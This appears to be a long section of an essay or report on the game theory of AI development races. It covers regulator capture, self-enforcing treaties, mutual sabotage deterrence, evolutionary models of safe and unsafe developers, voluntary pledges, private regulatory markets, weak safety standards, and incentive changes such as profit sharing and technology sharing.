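A regulator may depend on the companies it oversees for technical knowledge and for its staff's next jobs. Ministers may also press it to go easy on a company they consider vital to beating China. Suppose that, for such reasons, enforcing lowers the regulator's payoff by more than 1 in Basu's table. Standing aside is then its better choice in every row, and the equilibrium with restraint no longer exists. If parliament passed a stricter law, developers would have no reason to expect the regulator to apply it. Changing the regulator's interests would do more good, for instance by giving it its own technical staff and a budget that ministers can't easily cut.

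Political pressure can also push an agency to enforce. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced AI that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the essay, the bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the expected catastrophes don't happen and the agency's staff have little to do. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, which alarms teachers' unions. Legislators press the agency to act, and the agency wants to prove its value and protect its budget. It rereads the certificates, finds that a developer hasn't given enough assurance of safety, and perhaps sues. The legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

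The essay warns that such an agency would block useful applications of AI. The agency could also become worse at deterring dangerous ones. If a developer expects a lawsuit whether or not it follows the safety rules, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to follow them. In Basu's table, fining both developers 2 whatever they do would still leave each 1 better off racing, just as with no fine. Like Hobbes's subjects, developers need to be assured that they can avoid punishment by obeying the law.

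The scenario is invented, and abolishing the agency wouldn't remove the pressure. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that without even a modest regulator, politicians would respond to the first AI scandal with a broader and worse law.

### Agreements between states

No higher authority can make governments keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government keeps it because doing so is in its interest. The threat of retaliation is one way to achieve this. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that the other could shoot down its satellites in return.

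Retaliation is harder to organise when a treaty has many members, a problem the economist Scott Barrett examined in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back gives up 2.5 but brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 7.5, but a country that holds back alone has a net loss of 1.5.

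Three countries that hold back together get 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop too and the deserter gets nothing. Each therefore has a reason to stay. A fourth country would get 1.5 by joining, but 3 by staying outside while the other three hold back. So the treaty stops at three members, although all ten countries would be far better off if everyone joined. Members of a larger treaty could threaten to abandon it if anyone left, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too, and a potential deserter knows it.

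AI may be easier in this respect because so few states lead the race. If only the United States and China mattered, the treaty would end if either left, and neither could count on the other to hold back alone. That changes if a third country can catch up while both pause.

Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation involves both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, which earlier theorists had treated as separate kinds of problem. Even two states must first bargain over which agreement to have, like the AI developers who disagree about whether the laggard may catch up before a freeze. Each state is then tempted to cheat on the agreement.

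In his model, cooperation produces a gain of 1 per year. State 1 gets a share z and state 2 gets the rest. A state that secretly cheats gets a larger amount, a, until the other notices, which takes a time Δ. After that, cooperation ends for good and each state loses c per year. The states discount the future at a rate r, so a small r means that they care a lot about later years. State 1 keeps the agreement if

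rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

and the condition for state 2 has 1 − z in place of z.

Let a = 2, c = 1 and r = 1, which means that a payoff a year from now counts for 37 per cent of one today. With an equal split, the agreement holds if each state would discover cheating within about eight months. With a split of 80 to 20, the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat, and the limit falls to about six months. If r is only 0.1, later payoffs count for more, so the limits are ten times as long and the agreement is easier to enforce.

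Patience also makes the agreement harder to reach. Suppose the only two deals available are 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and each state holds out for the one that favours it. If neither gives in at once, Fearon's formula puts the expected delay at a quarter of a year divided by r, the annual rate at which the states discount future gains. That is three months when r is 1 and two and a half years when r is 0.1. The delay is longer for patient states because they place more value on decades of favourable terms and lose less by waiting another month.

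Fear of the race helps at both stages. If the yearly cost of failing to cooperate rises from 1 to 4, the expected delay at r = 0.1 falls from two and a half years to under nine months, and the limit on detection at r = 1 rises from six months to about fourteen.

Fearon assumes that a state that discovers it has been cheated can still retaliate, and that both states then carry on without an agreement. This assumption suits trade better than AI, because a state that secretly built a superintelligence before its cheating was detected might have no retaliation to fear. Inspectors would then have to find a violation before it could decide the race, however patient both governments were.

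Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to bargain hard if they expect that no agreement could be enforced. They can refuse every offer, or sign at once and ignore the agreement. A long dispute over the terms of an AI treaty might therefore suggest, more than a quick signature would, that states think the treaty could be enforced.

### Threats against a rival's AI project

A state could also threaten to wreck a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this kind of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage is supposed to stop every state from trying.

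An enforcer can threaten something as bad as what the parties already fear, because an attack on a data centre could start the war that both sides dread. The argument against outside enforcement depends on the opposite assumption, that an enforcer can only threaten something milder. But the state making the threat would have to fight in that war too, so its rival may not believe the threat.

A threat to strike a rival's AI project is less credible when the war that the strike might start would be worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 20 if its rival's project succeeded. An air strike has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 100. On average, striking prevents a loss of 12 and causes a loss of 10, so the state would strike. If it would lose 200 in the war, the average loss from striking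 rises to 20, more than the 12 it prevents, and the rival can safely ignore the threat.

If a cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project and only a 1 per cent chance of starting the more terrible war, it prevents a loss of 6 on average and causes a loss of 2. The rival has more reason to expect a cyberattack than an air strike, though it has less to fear from it. A cyberattack may only delay the project, as the Stuxnet computer worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme by destroying centrifuges, but in a race this close, delay could still be a serious penalty.

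Critics of the proposal doubt that a government could tell when its rival was close to a decisive system, as the proposal requires, because improvements in software are harder to spot from outside than a missile silo. A developer could also keep copies of its work in several places. Mutual sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that is hard to miss. Under mutual sabotage, a state has to attack first, based on an estimate of what its rival's computers will soon be able to do.

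If that estimate is unreliable, a state that slows down may be attacked anyway, so it has a reason to hide its data centres or hurry to finish before the attack. A believable threat of sabotage therefore has to come with a believable promise not to attack a rival that holds back, and both sides need to agree on what would trigger an attack. Inspections would help with both the promise and the agreement.

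States can also misjudge how far a rival is willing to go, since each gains by appearing more determined than it is. They also have historical reasons to doubt a threat from an equal. The United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s, even while it had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither could hit back as hard as the United States or China could today.

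## Models of AI companies under fines, rewards and safety standards

A regulator can fine AI developers in its own territory, slow them down, reward them for caution or make them meet a safety standard. Researchers have built formal models of how developers would respond, and in some of them a well-meant rule makes matters worse.

### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to complete a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. But an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It may also be caught at any step, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

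Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour spreads in a population of 100 developers. The developers meet in pairs, tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally try something different. Unlike the countries in RAND's model, they don't calculate their best choices.

Suppose the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Ignoring the small sums earned along the way, two safe developers get an average of 50 each per step. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so without setbacks they would get 75 each per step. A lone unsafe developer would get 150 and its safe rival nothing. The unsafe payoffs in the table are lower because they account for the chance of a setback.

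| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 120 | 60 each | Unsafe conduct |
| 50% | 50 each | 75 | 37.5 each | Unsafe conduct |
| 70% | 50 each | 45 | 22.5 each | Unsafe conduct |
| 80% | 50 each | 30 | 15 each | Safe conduct |

When the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers earn more if they all take it, and Han and colleagues see no reason to stop them. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback is enough to make safe conduct spread. They call the range between these two levels the dilemma zone, where all developers would earn more by being safe but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. In a short race like this one, they find that regulation helps only in that zone.

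Within the dilemma zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at 50 per cent and a coordination game at 70 per cent. The change comes at 67 per cent, a threshold that follows from the payoffs, although Han and colleagues don't give it. Above that threshold, developers who trusted each other could stay safe without a penalty. Unsafe conduct still spreads at 70 per cent because a developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival has an average payoff of about 34 if it is unsafe and only 25 if it is safe.

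With more than two racers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others.

Being caught hardly matters in this short race, because a developer loses at most 4 for that step, while the prize is worth 100 per step. Even losing its income for all the remaining steps does not move the zones. A regulator that can only reduce current income is in the same position as the enforcer whose largest fine is small compared with the prize.

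In a race of a million steps, the same prize adds only 0.01 per step, so developers care mainly about current income. Detection and retaliation both become powerful. Developers in the model that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do well in long races without help from a regulator.

Han and colleagues warn that monitoring can go too far. Suppose a regulator catches unsafe conduct half the time, and unsafe development carries a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Two safe developers earn 1 each per step, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.2 each. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 1.8, because it takes the whole market whenever the regulator catches the rival. So both stay safe and earn 1 each instead of 1.2.

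That is a loss only if welfare means what the developers themselves earn, as it does in this model. In the short race with a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. But if one such race in five ends in a disaster that also harms the public, and that harm is worth more than two thirds of the prize, society is better off with two safe developers.

The case for speed also depends on averaging payoffs over the steps, so that a prize won in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. Averaging makes sense for a company that moves straight on to its next product. If there is only one prize, worth the same whenever it is won, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk, and there is no longer a region where Han and colleagues advise against regulation.

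### Rivals who punish and reward

In a later model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers do the enforcing, with no outside body. Some slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous step, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Others speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

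Suppose an unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5, its rival moves at 1, and the rival can punish it by reducing its speed by 1. If punishing slows the rival by 0.3, the rival moves at 0.7 against the unsafe developer's 0.5 and wins the race. If punishing slows the rival by 1, the rival stops and the unsafe developer still wins, but later.

Punishment can also work if it brings both the punisher and its target to a complete halt, because an unsafe developer then gains nothing from meeting a punisher. The result then depends on whether two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, and they do throughout the dilemma zone. Punishers are therefore at no disadvantage against unsafe developers anywhere in the zone.

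As with threats of sabotage between states, a real rival might doubt that anyone would carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher. The problem doesn't arise in the model because its punishers follow a fixed rule and always punish.

When punishment is strong and easy to impose, it also suppresses unsafe conduct where the risk is low and all the developers would have earned more by taking it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe developers with help doesn't cause over-regulation, but it is easy to exploit. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none gets ahead of the one that helped it, so helpers remain rare.

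Helpers can still make a difference, provided that the help adds more speed than the helper loses. If it adds 3 and the helper loses 1.5, helpers can compete with unsafe developers once the risk exceeds 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary safe developers. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. However, their model assumes that making a safe developer faster has no downside. If one purpose of regulation is to give safety research time to catch up, rewarding developers with extra speed defeats that purpose.

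### Penalties for breaking a pledge

A regulator that punishes developers without knowing how risky a technology is may over-regulate it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose voluntary pledges as a way to avoid this. Under their proposal, two developers can each pledge to act safely before the race, and the pledge binds only if both make it. The penalty applies only to a developer that pledges and then acts unsafely, not to one that refuses to pledge. Either the rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, could impose it.

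In this model, developers that are willing to pledge race if their rival won't join them, so a developer can't easily win by refusing. When the risk is 50 per cent, two developers that keep their pledges each get a payoff of 50, while one that refuses gets 37.5 because its rival is unsafe too. When the risk is 20 per cent, refusing brings 60 and pledging brings 50, so developers refuse. The regulator doesn't need to know which case applies, because developers join when joint safety gives them a higher payoff.

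Developers may also make the pledge and then break it. At 50 per cent, a developer that breaks its pledge without punishment gets 75, and the rival that trusted it gets nothing. In the simulations, cheats survive when punishment does them little harm compared with the harm to the punisher. Developers also free-ride by keeping their own pledges but leaving punishment to others. An outside institution avoids both problems because it doesn't have to slow itself down to punish. In the simulations, its penalties for pledge-breakers greatly reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without affecting low-risk development.

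*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares punishing all unsafe conduct with punishing only broken pledges. Both reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but only the first also reduces it where the risk is low.

The weak point is the assumption that every breach is discovered at the next step. A company could hide a skipped safety test for much longer. At 50 per cent risk, breaking the pledge brings 75 instead of 50, a gain of 25. If an institution discovered only one breach in four, its penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter cheating, but the company has only 75 to lose. Even a penalty of the full 75 would deter cheating only if the institution discovered more than a third of breaches.

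### How to pay a private regulator

An institution that could catch that many would need a reason to act. Basu's enforcer had to earn more by acting than by doing nothing, and *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies the same idea to AI. It models a "regulatory market", a scheme that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. A government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the companies meet them.

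Each regulator either spends 1 unit on good tools and staff, which lets it catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies, or spends nothing and catches none. Companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. A regulator slows each unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

The government might offer the regulator a bounty of, say, 3 for each unsafe company it catches. Against companies that are always unsafe, a good regulator invests 1 and expects 1.8 in bounties, for a profit of 0.8. But companies that know they face a good regulator will act safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. A careless regulator loses nothing. Raising the bounty to 30 doesn't help, because the regulator can't collect it when companies act safely. In the simulations, regulators stop investing and the companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues compare such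 regulators to the credit-rating agencies that missed new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

One recommendation is to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back if the government finds an unsafe company that the regulator missed. If the payment is 1.2 and companies behave safely only under scrutiny, a regulator with good tools keeps 0.2 after its costs, while a careless one loses the whole payment. This makes investing in good tools the better choice, as long as the payment exceeds their cost.

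This doesn't work perfectly. If companies become safe out of habit, a careless regulator gets a payoff of 1.2, while a good one still gets only 0.2. Regulators therefore lower their standards, and unsafe conduct returns for a while.

The scheme also needs a government that can tell what its regulators have missed, and Bova and colleagues assume that it always can. If the government discovers only half the misses, a careless regulator keeps the payment half the time, and the payment has to exceed 2 rather than 1 to make careful work worthwhile. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than five in six misses. A government that could do this would already know a great deal about the companies, so it is less clear why it would need private regulators.

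Bova and colleagues argue that a government regulator would keep enforcing when it should stop. In their model, with the same 60 per cent detection rate, it deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, while the private market deters almost all of it. But the government regulator also punishes companies whose risks are low. Private regulators give up when they can't deter anyone, which Bova and colleagues consider an advantage.

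The size of this advantage depends on who would suffer in a disaster. In an illustrative example about language models, Bova and colleagues suppose that the risk of disaster is around 50 per cent and that skipping precautions makes a company about four times as fast. They conclude that regulation would mostly do harm, because at that speed the dilemma zone begins only at a risk of 75 per cent. The model can favour taking a 50 per cent risk because it assumes that the company bears the whole loss. In another version, which includes harm to outsiders, over-regulation stops being an important concern once that harm is large enough. If AI could cause a catastrophe, constant government regulation looks better than a market in which regulation sometimes eases.

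They suggest that private regulators could also enforce voluntary pledges, since better detection would make them more believable. But pledges reflect only what developers themselves stand to lose, so they can't replace government targets when other people are at risk.

Getting people to take part is a separate problem from getting them to comply. A private regulator may stay out of a market if missing one unsafe company could ruin the regulator. Bova and colleagues cite earlier evolutionary work that found rewards for participation to be as important as rewards for compliance. Their own model mostly leaves out the participation problem, because it assumes that the government makes every company hire a regulator and that a careless regulator does no worse inside the market than outside it.

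### When a weak standard lowers safety

A regulator can also set a minimum safety standard and let companies decide how to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how such a standard can make a product less safe. They analyze two companies that are partners rather than rivals. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or law. Each can make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

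Suppose each unit of safety brings in 100, which the two companies split equally, and adding an amount x costs a company 100x². Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because beyond that a little more safety costs a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 18.75.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.45. The product was already at 0.5, and the rule causes it to fall to 0.45. The general developer moves first, and it now knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 whatever happens. It therefore adds nothing, spends nothing and collects 22.5, up from 18.75 before the rule. The specialist does all the work and is left with 2.25, which is still slightly better than giving up.

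| Minimum standard | Added by general developer | Total safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 22.50 | 2.25 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 12.50 | 31.25 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

With this equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires if it applies only to the specialist. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the general developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop that far. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard on the specialist backfires. In a revised version of the paper, they add that a standard can also backfire when it covers both companies, but not when it covers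 only the general developer.

In the last row of the table, the regulator requires more of both companies, and both make more money than they did without regulation. The paper proves that this is generally possible with standards slightly above what each company would do by itself. The companies don't do this without a regulator because neither can trust the other. If they agreed on a safety level of 1 and the general developer added its 0.5, the specialist would make 25 by keeping its word but 31.25 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the general developer with 12.5. The general developer can foresee this, so it doesn't add 0.5.

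The regulator solves a coordination problem in the everyday sense that it gets two companies to do what both would prefer. Strictly speaking, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so announcing the standard wouldn't be enough. Laufer and colleagues point out that such companies would be willing to pay for regulation, which may help explain why some firms ask for it.

Their model assumes that everyone obeys the standard. If the general developer could count on the specialist to reach 1, it could add only about 0.29, the least that would keep the specialist from giving up. Its profit would rise from 25 to about 41.4. To deter this, the expected penalty must exceed the gain of 16.4. A regulator that catches one violation in four would need a fine of almost 66, which is more than the developer's entire profit of 41.4. If the fine cannot exceed that profit, the regulator has to catch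 about two violations in five.

The model also leaves out competition. A general developer racing a rival may lose customers while it adds safety, and customers may not pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The result applies most directly to laws that divide duties between those who build AI models and those who adapt them, and less directly to whether OpenAI would slow down for Google.

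### Developers who can leave

In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies can abandon the product but can't move abroad. If the regulator makes each company supply half of the required safety, their profits rise with the standard until it reaches 1. Profits then fall, returning to the unregulated level at 1.5 and reaching zero at 2. If the standard is above 2, the companies abandon the product.

If both companies could move to a country without a standard and still sell to the same customers, they would leave once the standard passed 1.5. The regulator could still raise safety to three times its unregulated level, because a moderate standard makes the companies better off than they would be abroad. If the standard applied to every product sold in the regulator's market, as the EU's conditions can, the companies couldn't escape it by moving their headquarters.

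Rivals in a race have more to gain by leaving. In Han and colleagues' short race with a 50 per cent risk, a developer that moves abroad and becomes unsafe gets 75 instead of 50, provided that its rival stays at home and remains safe. Moving would have to reduce its payoff by more than 25 to keep it at home. The rule from the pledge model removes this temptation by letting the developer at home race whenever its rival leaves, so that the one that left gets only 37.5. But applying the rule exposes the public to two unsafe developers, so the regulator has to hope that the threat of it is enough to stop developers from leaving.

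Whether a real developer would leave or cheat depends on factors such as how much time it saves by skipping precautions and how likely a disaster is, for which the researchers had to choose values. Han and colleagues point to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People learn what a technology does only once it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. A regulator may therefore have to act before it knows whether it is in the dilemma zone. It has more control over its chance of catching a violation, which it can raise by hiring inspectors and getting access to developers' records.

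## Changing what developers stand to gain or lose

Better inspection raises the expected penalty for racing. Reducing what developers can gain from a race also makes it easier to stop. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, with A = 10 for first place, B = 2 for second and x = 0.25, the gain from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is 2, which exceeds the shared risk cost, c, of 1. Each lower row in this table changes one of those numbers.

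| Change | Gain from racing | Shared risk cost | How likely the rival's restraint must be before restraint pays | Expected penalty that ends joint racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Even certainty is too little | 2 |
| Second place is worth 7 instead of 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| A cautious country beats a racing one 40% of the time instead of 25% | 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Both countries put the shared risk cost at 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 2 |

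Any one of these changes turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But without a penalty, none of them ends joint racing, because racing is still a developer's best response to a rival that races.

### Making second place better

Second place may already be worth more than racers assume. Abraham and colleagues point out that whoever is behind can benefit from the leader's work, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. A country that profits from AI mainly by using it loses less when another country builds it first. If second place were better than first, each country would prefer to let the other lead.

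Racers could also agree to share the winnings. Suppose the winner in RAND's table must pay the loser 3. First place is then worth 7 and second place 5, and the gain from racing falls from 2 to 0.5. At c = 1, any payment above 2 makes joint restraint an equilibrium.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers a different kind of profit sharing for such a race. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of society. This narrows the gap more slowly than a payment between rivals, because a gift to outsiders lowers A without raising B. The winner would have to give away more than 4 to make joint restraint an equilibrium. Joint restraint would then be worth less than 4 to each racer, compared with 6 under a payment between rivals and 5 from racing without the clause. The racers therefore have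 no reason to sign unless they care about what the money does.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the commercial prize for winning contributes to a race. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets there earlier has better odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

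In Gan's starting scenario, the labs spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay makes catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Gan measures this risk as accumulated hazard, on a scale where 100 points mean a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Labs that decide jointly accept a month's delay if it removes at least 0.25 points, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab accepts it only if it removes at least 8.3 points. The requirement rises from 0.25 to 0.75 points because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, and competition for the prize adds the other 7.5.

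| Scenario | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| A head start improves a lab's odds half as much | 8% | 49% |
| A head start doesn't improve its odds | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |
| All labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

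Halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain has about the same effect as halving the value of a head start.

These figures depend heavily on the scenario. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule in the main scenario, where racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but 69 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the model can't confirm that the prize is what drives real labs.

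### Making speed matter less

Developers would also have less reason to rush if a small lead gave them less of an advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a slight performance advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. In a commercial race, an early lead matters less if customers can easily switch to a later model. Rules that let a business move its data and software from one AI company to another could therefore slow the race a little, even if they contain no safety requirements.

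Abraham and colleagues also suggest that hurried development might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash might then stall the developer. In their table, this would raise x, the cautious country's chance of arriving first. But if one company's accident leads to restrictions on every company, the careful rival also loses time and x does not change.

### Sharing technology with those who hold back

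In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use nuclear power.

In one model, two states gain from each advance in knowledge, but some new technologies turn out to harm both. The first state to reach a final milestone also gets a large reward. The leader can share part of what it learns, and each state can respond to what the other has done.

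Money would be a less reliable payment than shared technology. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays every year, it will eventually be so far ahead that it no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

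Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, a race is avoidable only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader has little reason to offer concessions to a laggard that poses no threat, while a laggard that is almost level may prefer its chance of winning to what the leader offers. Amodei estimates that Chinese models trail by no more than six to twelve months, but this doesn't settle whether the gap between the United States and China is too large, too small or in between.

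The bargain can survive without perfect monitoring because a laggard that cheats risks losing all future technology. Suppose the laggard receives technology worth 2 a year, a secret research programme would bring it another 2 a year, and it values each year's benefits at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If the leader discovers the programme, both benefits end for good. Complying is worth 20 in total, and cheating is worth less if the chance of discovery is above 11 per cent a year. The laggard can also catch the leader cheating if the leader sells products based on a discovery it never shared.

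If the secret programme were worth 5 a year because it might win the race, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 28 per cent to deter cheating. Once a cheat has won, ending the exchange of technology may no longer hurt it.

Sharing technology may also help a party that breaks the agreement win the race. Critics of the nuclear bargain worry that civilian assistance has brought some countries closer to a bomb. This risk is harder to avoid with AI, because a better programming assistant can speed up both ordinary software work and research into more powerful AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) suggests an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses, but the same model can serve both. The leader can't remove the danger by sharing only technology that is useless in a race, because the laggard's ability to resume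 racing is what gives the leader a reason to keep to the agreement.

Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. The labs then stop competing because none can get ahead. Each lab also takes into account all the risk its research adds, because that research advances every other lab too. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs could delay publication or keep some findings private, which would bring back some of the competition. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the published research.

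### Fewer racers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in "doom".

In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms in the market is below a critical level. Above that level, they can expect to lose by achieving it, but they race anyway. Suppose that a firm gains 100 if it achieves AGI without causing doom, and that every firm loses 100 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. If there are two firms and the chance of doom is 30 per cent, the winner can expect 70 − 30 = 40. If there are six firms and the chance is 60 per cent, the winner can expect 40 − 60 = −20, but a firm that loses to a rival can expect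 −60. Each firm would therefore rather build AGI than let a rival build it, even though all six would be better off if nobody did.

Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they had joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest as fast as possible in a project they expect to lose money on.

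Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting firms' resources, for instance by restricting chips, always delays AGI, but that the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because some of them go to safety, so a limit on chips could make AGI riskier when it comes. In a crowded market, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with support for those that remain.

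Gan's results on market size are similar, though in that model each lab keeps its own computing power when others join. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, assuming that three labs working at a given pace create no more danger than two. If each additional lab adds its own danger, the labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, up to five.

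A firm can also try to slow its rivals by committing itself to caution. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down, which can leave everyone better off. Gan is less optimistic. A little restraint slows the rival when there are only two labs, but when there are three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and otherwise they speed up. Greater restraint does slow the rivals in Gan's main scenario. If one lab nearly stops its research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if all three labs adopted it.

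A government could enter the race itself with a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments, and the Harris School explains that it can encourage private competitors to be more careful. Additional firms make things worse in the model, but this entrant differs because it isn't trying to be fastest. The benefit would be lost if ministers rushed the project because it was falling behind.

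### Agreeing on the danger

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could share an interest in restraint if both thought the risk from rushing outweighed the advantage of arriving first. If evidence convinced only one of them, the other would keep racing. The assessment also has to be common knowledge, meaning that each government holds it, knows that the other holds it, and knows that the other knows this.

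A rival is a poor source of such evidence. At c = 1, a country gets 7 by racing alone and 6 if both hold back, so it would gain by exaggerating the danger to persuade its rival to hold back, then racing. Each side would have more reason to believe a test that its own scientists could repeat, but sharing the details of a dangerous test might help the rival build the system.

Fear of a shared disaster may influence developers more than RAND's single-decision model suggests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

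When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels, pacing is the only equilibrium. Under pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, while the leader goes only a certain distance beyond what safety knowledge can handle and then waits.

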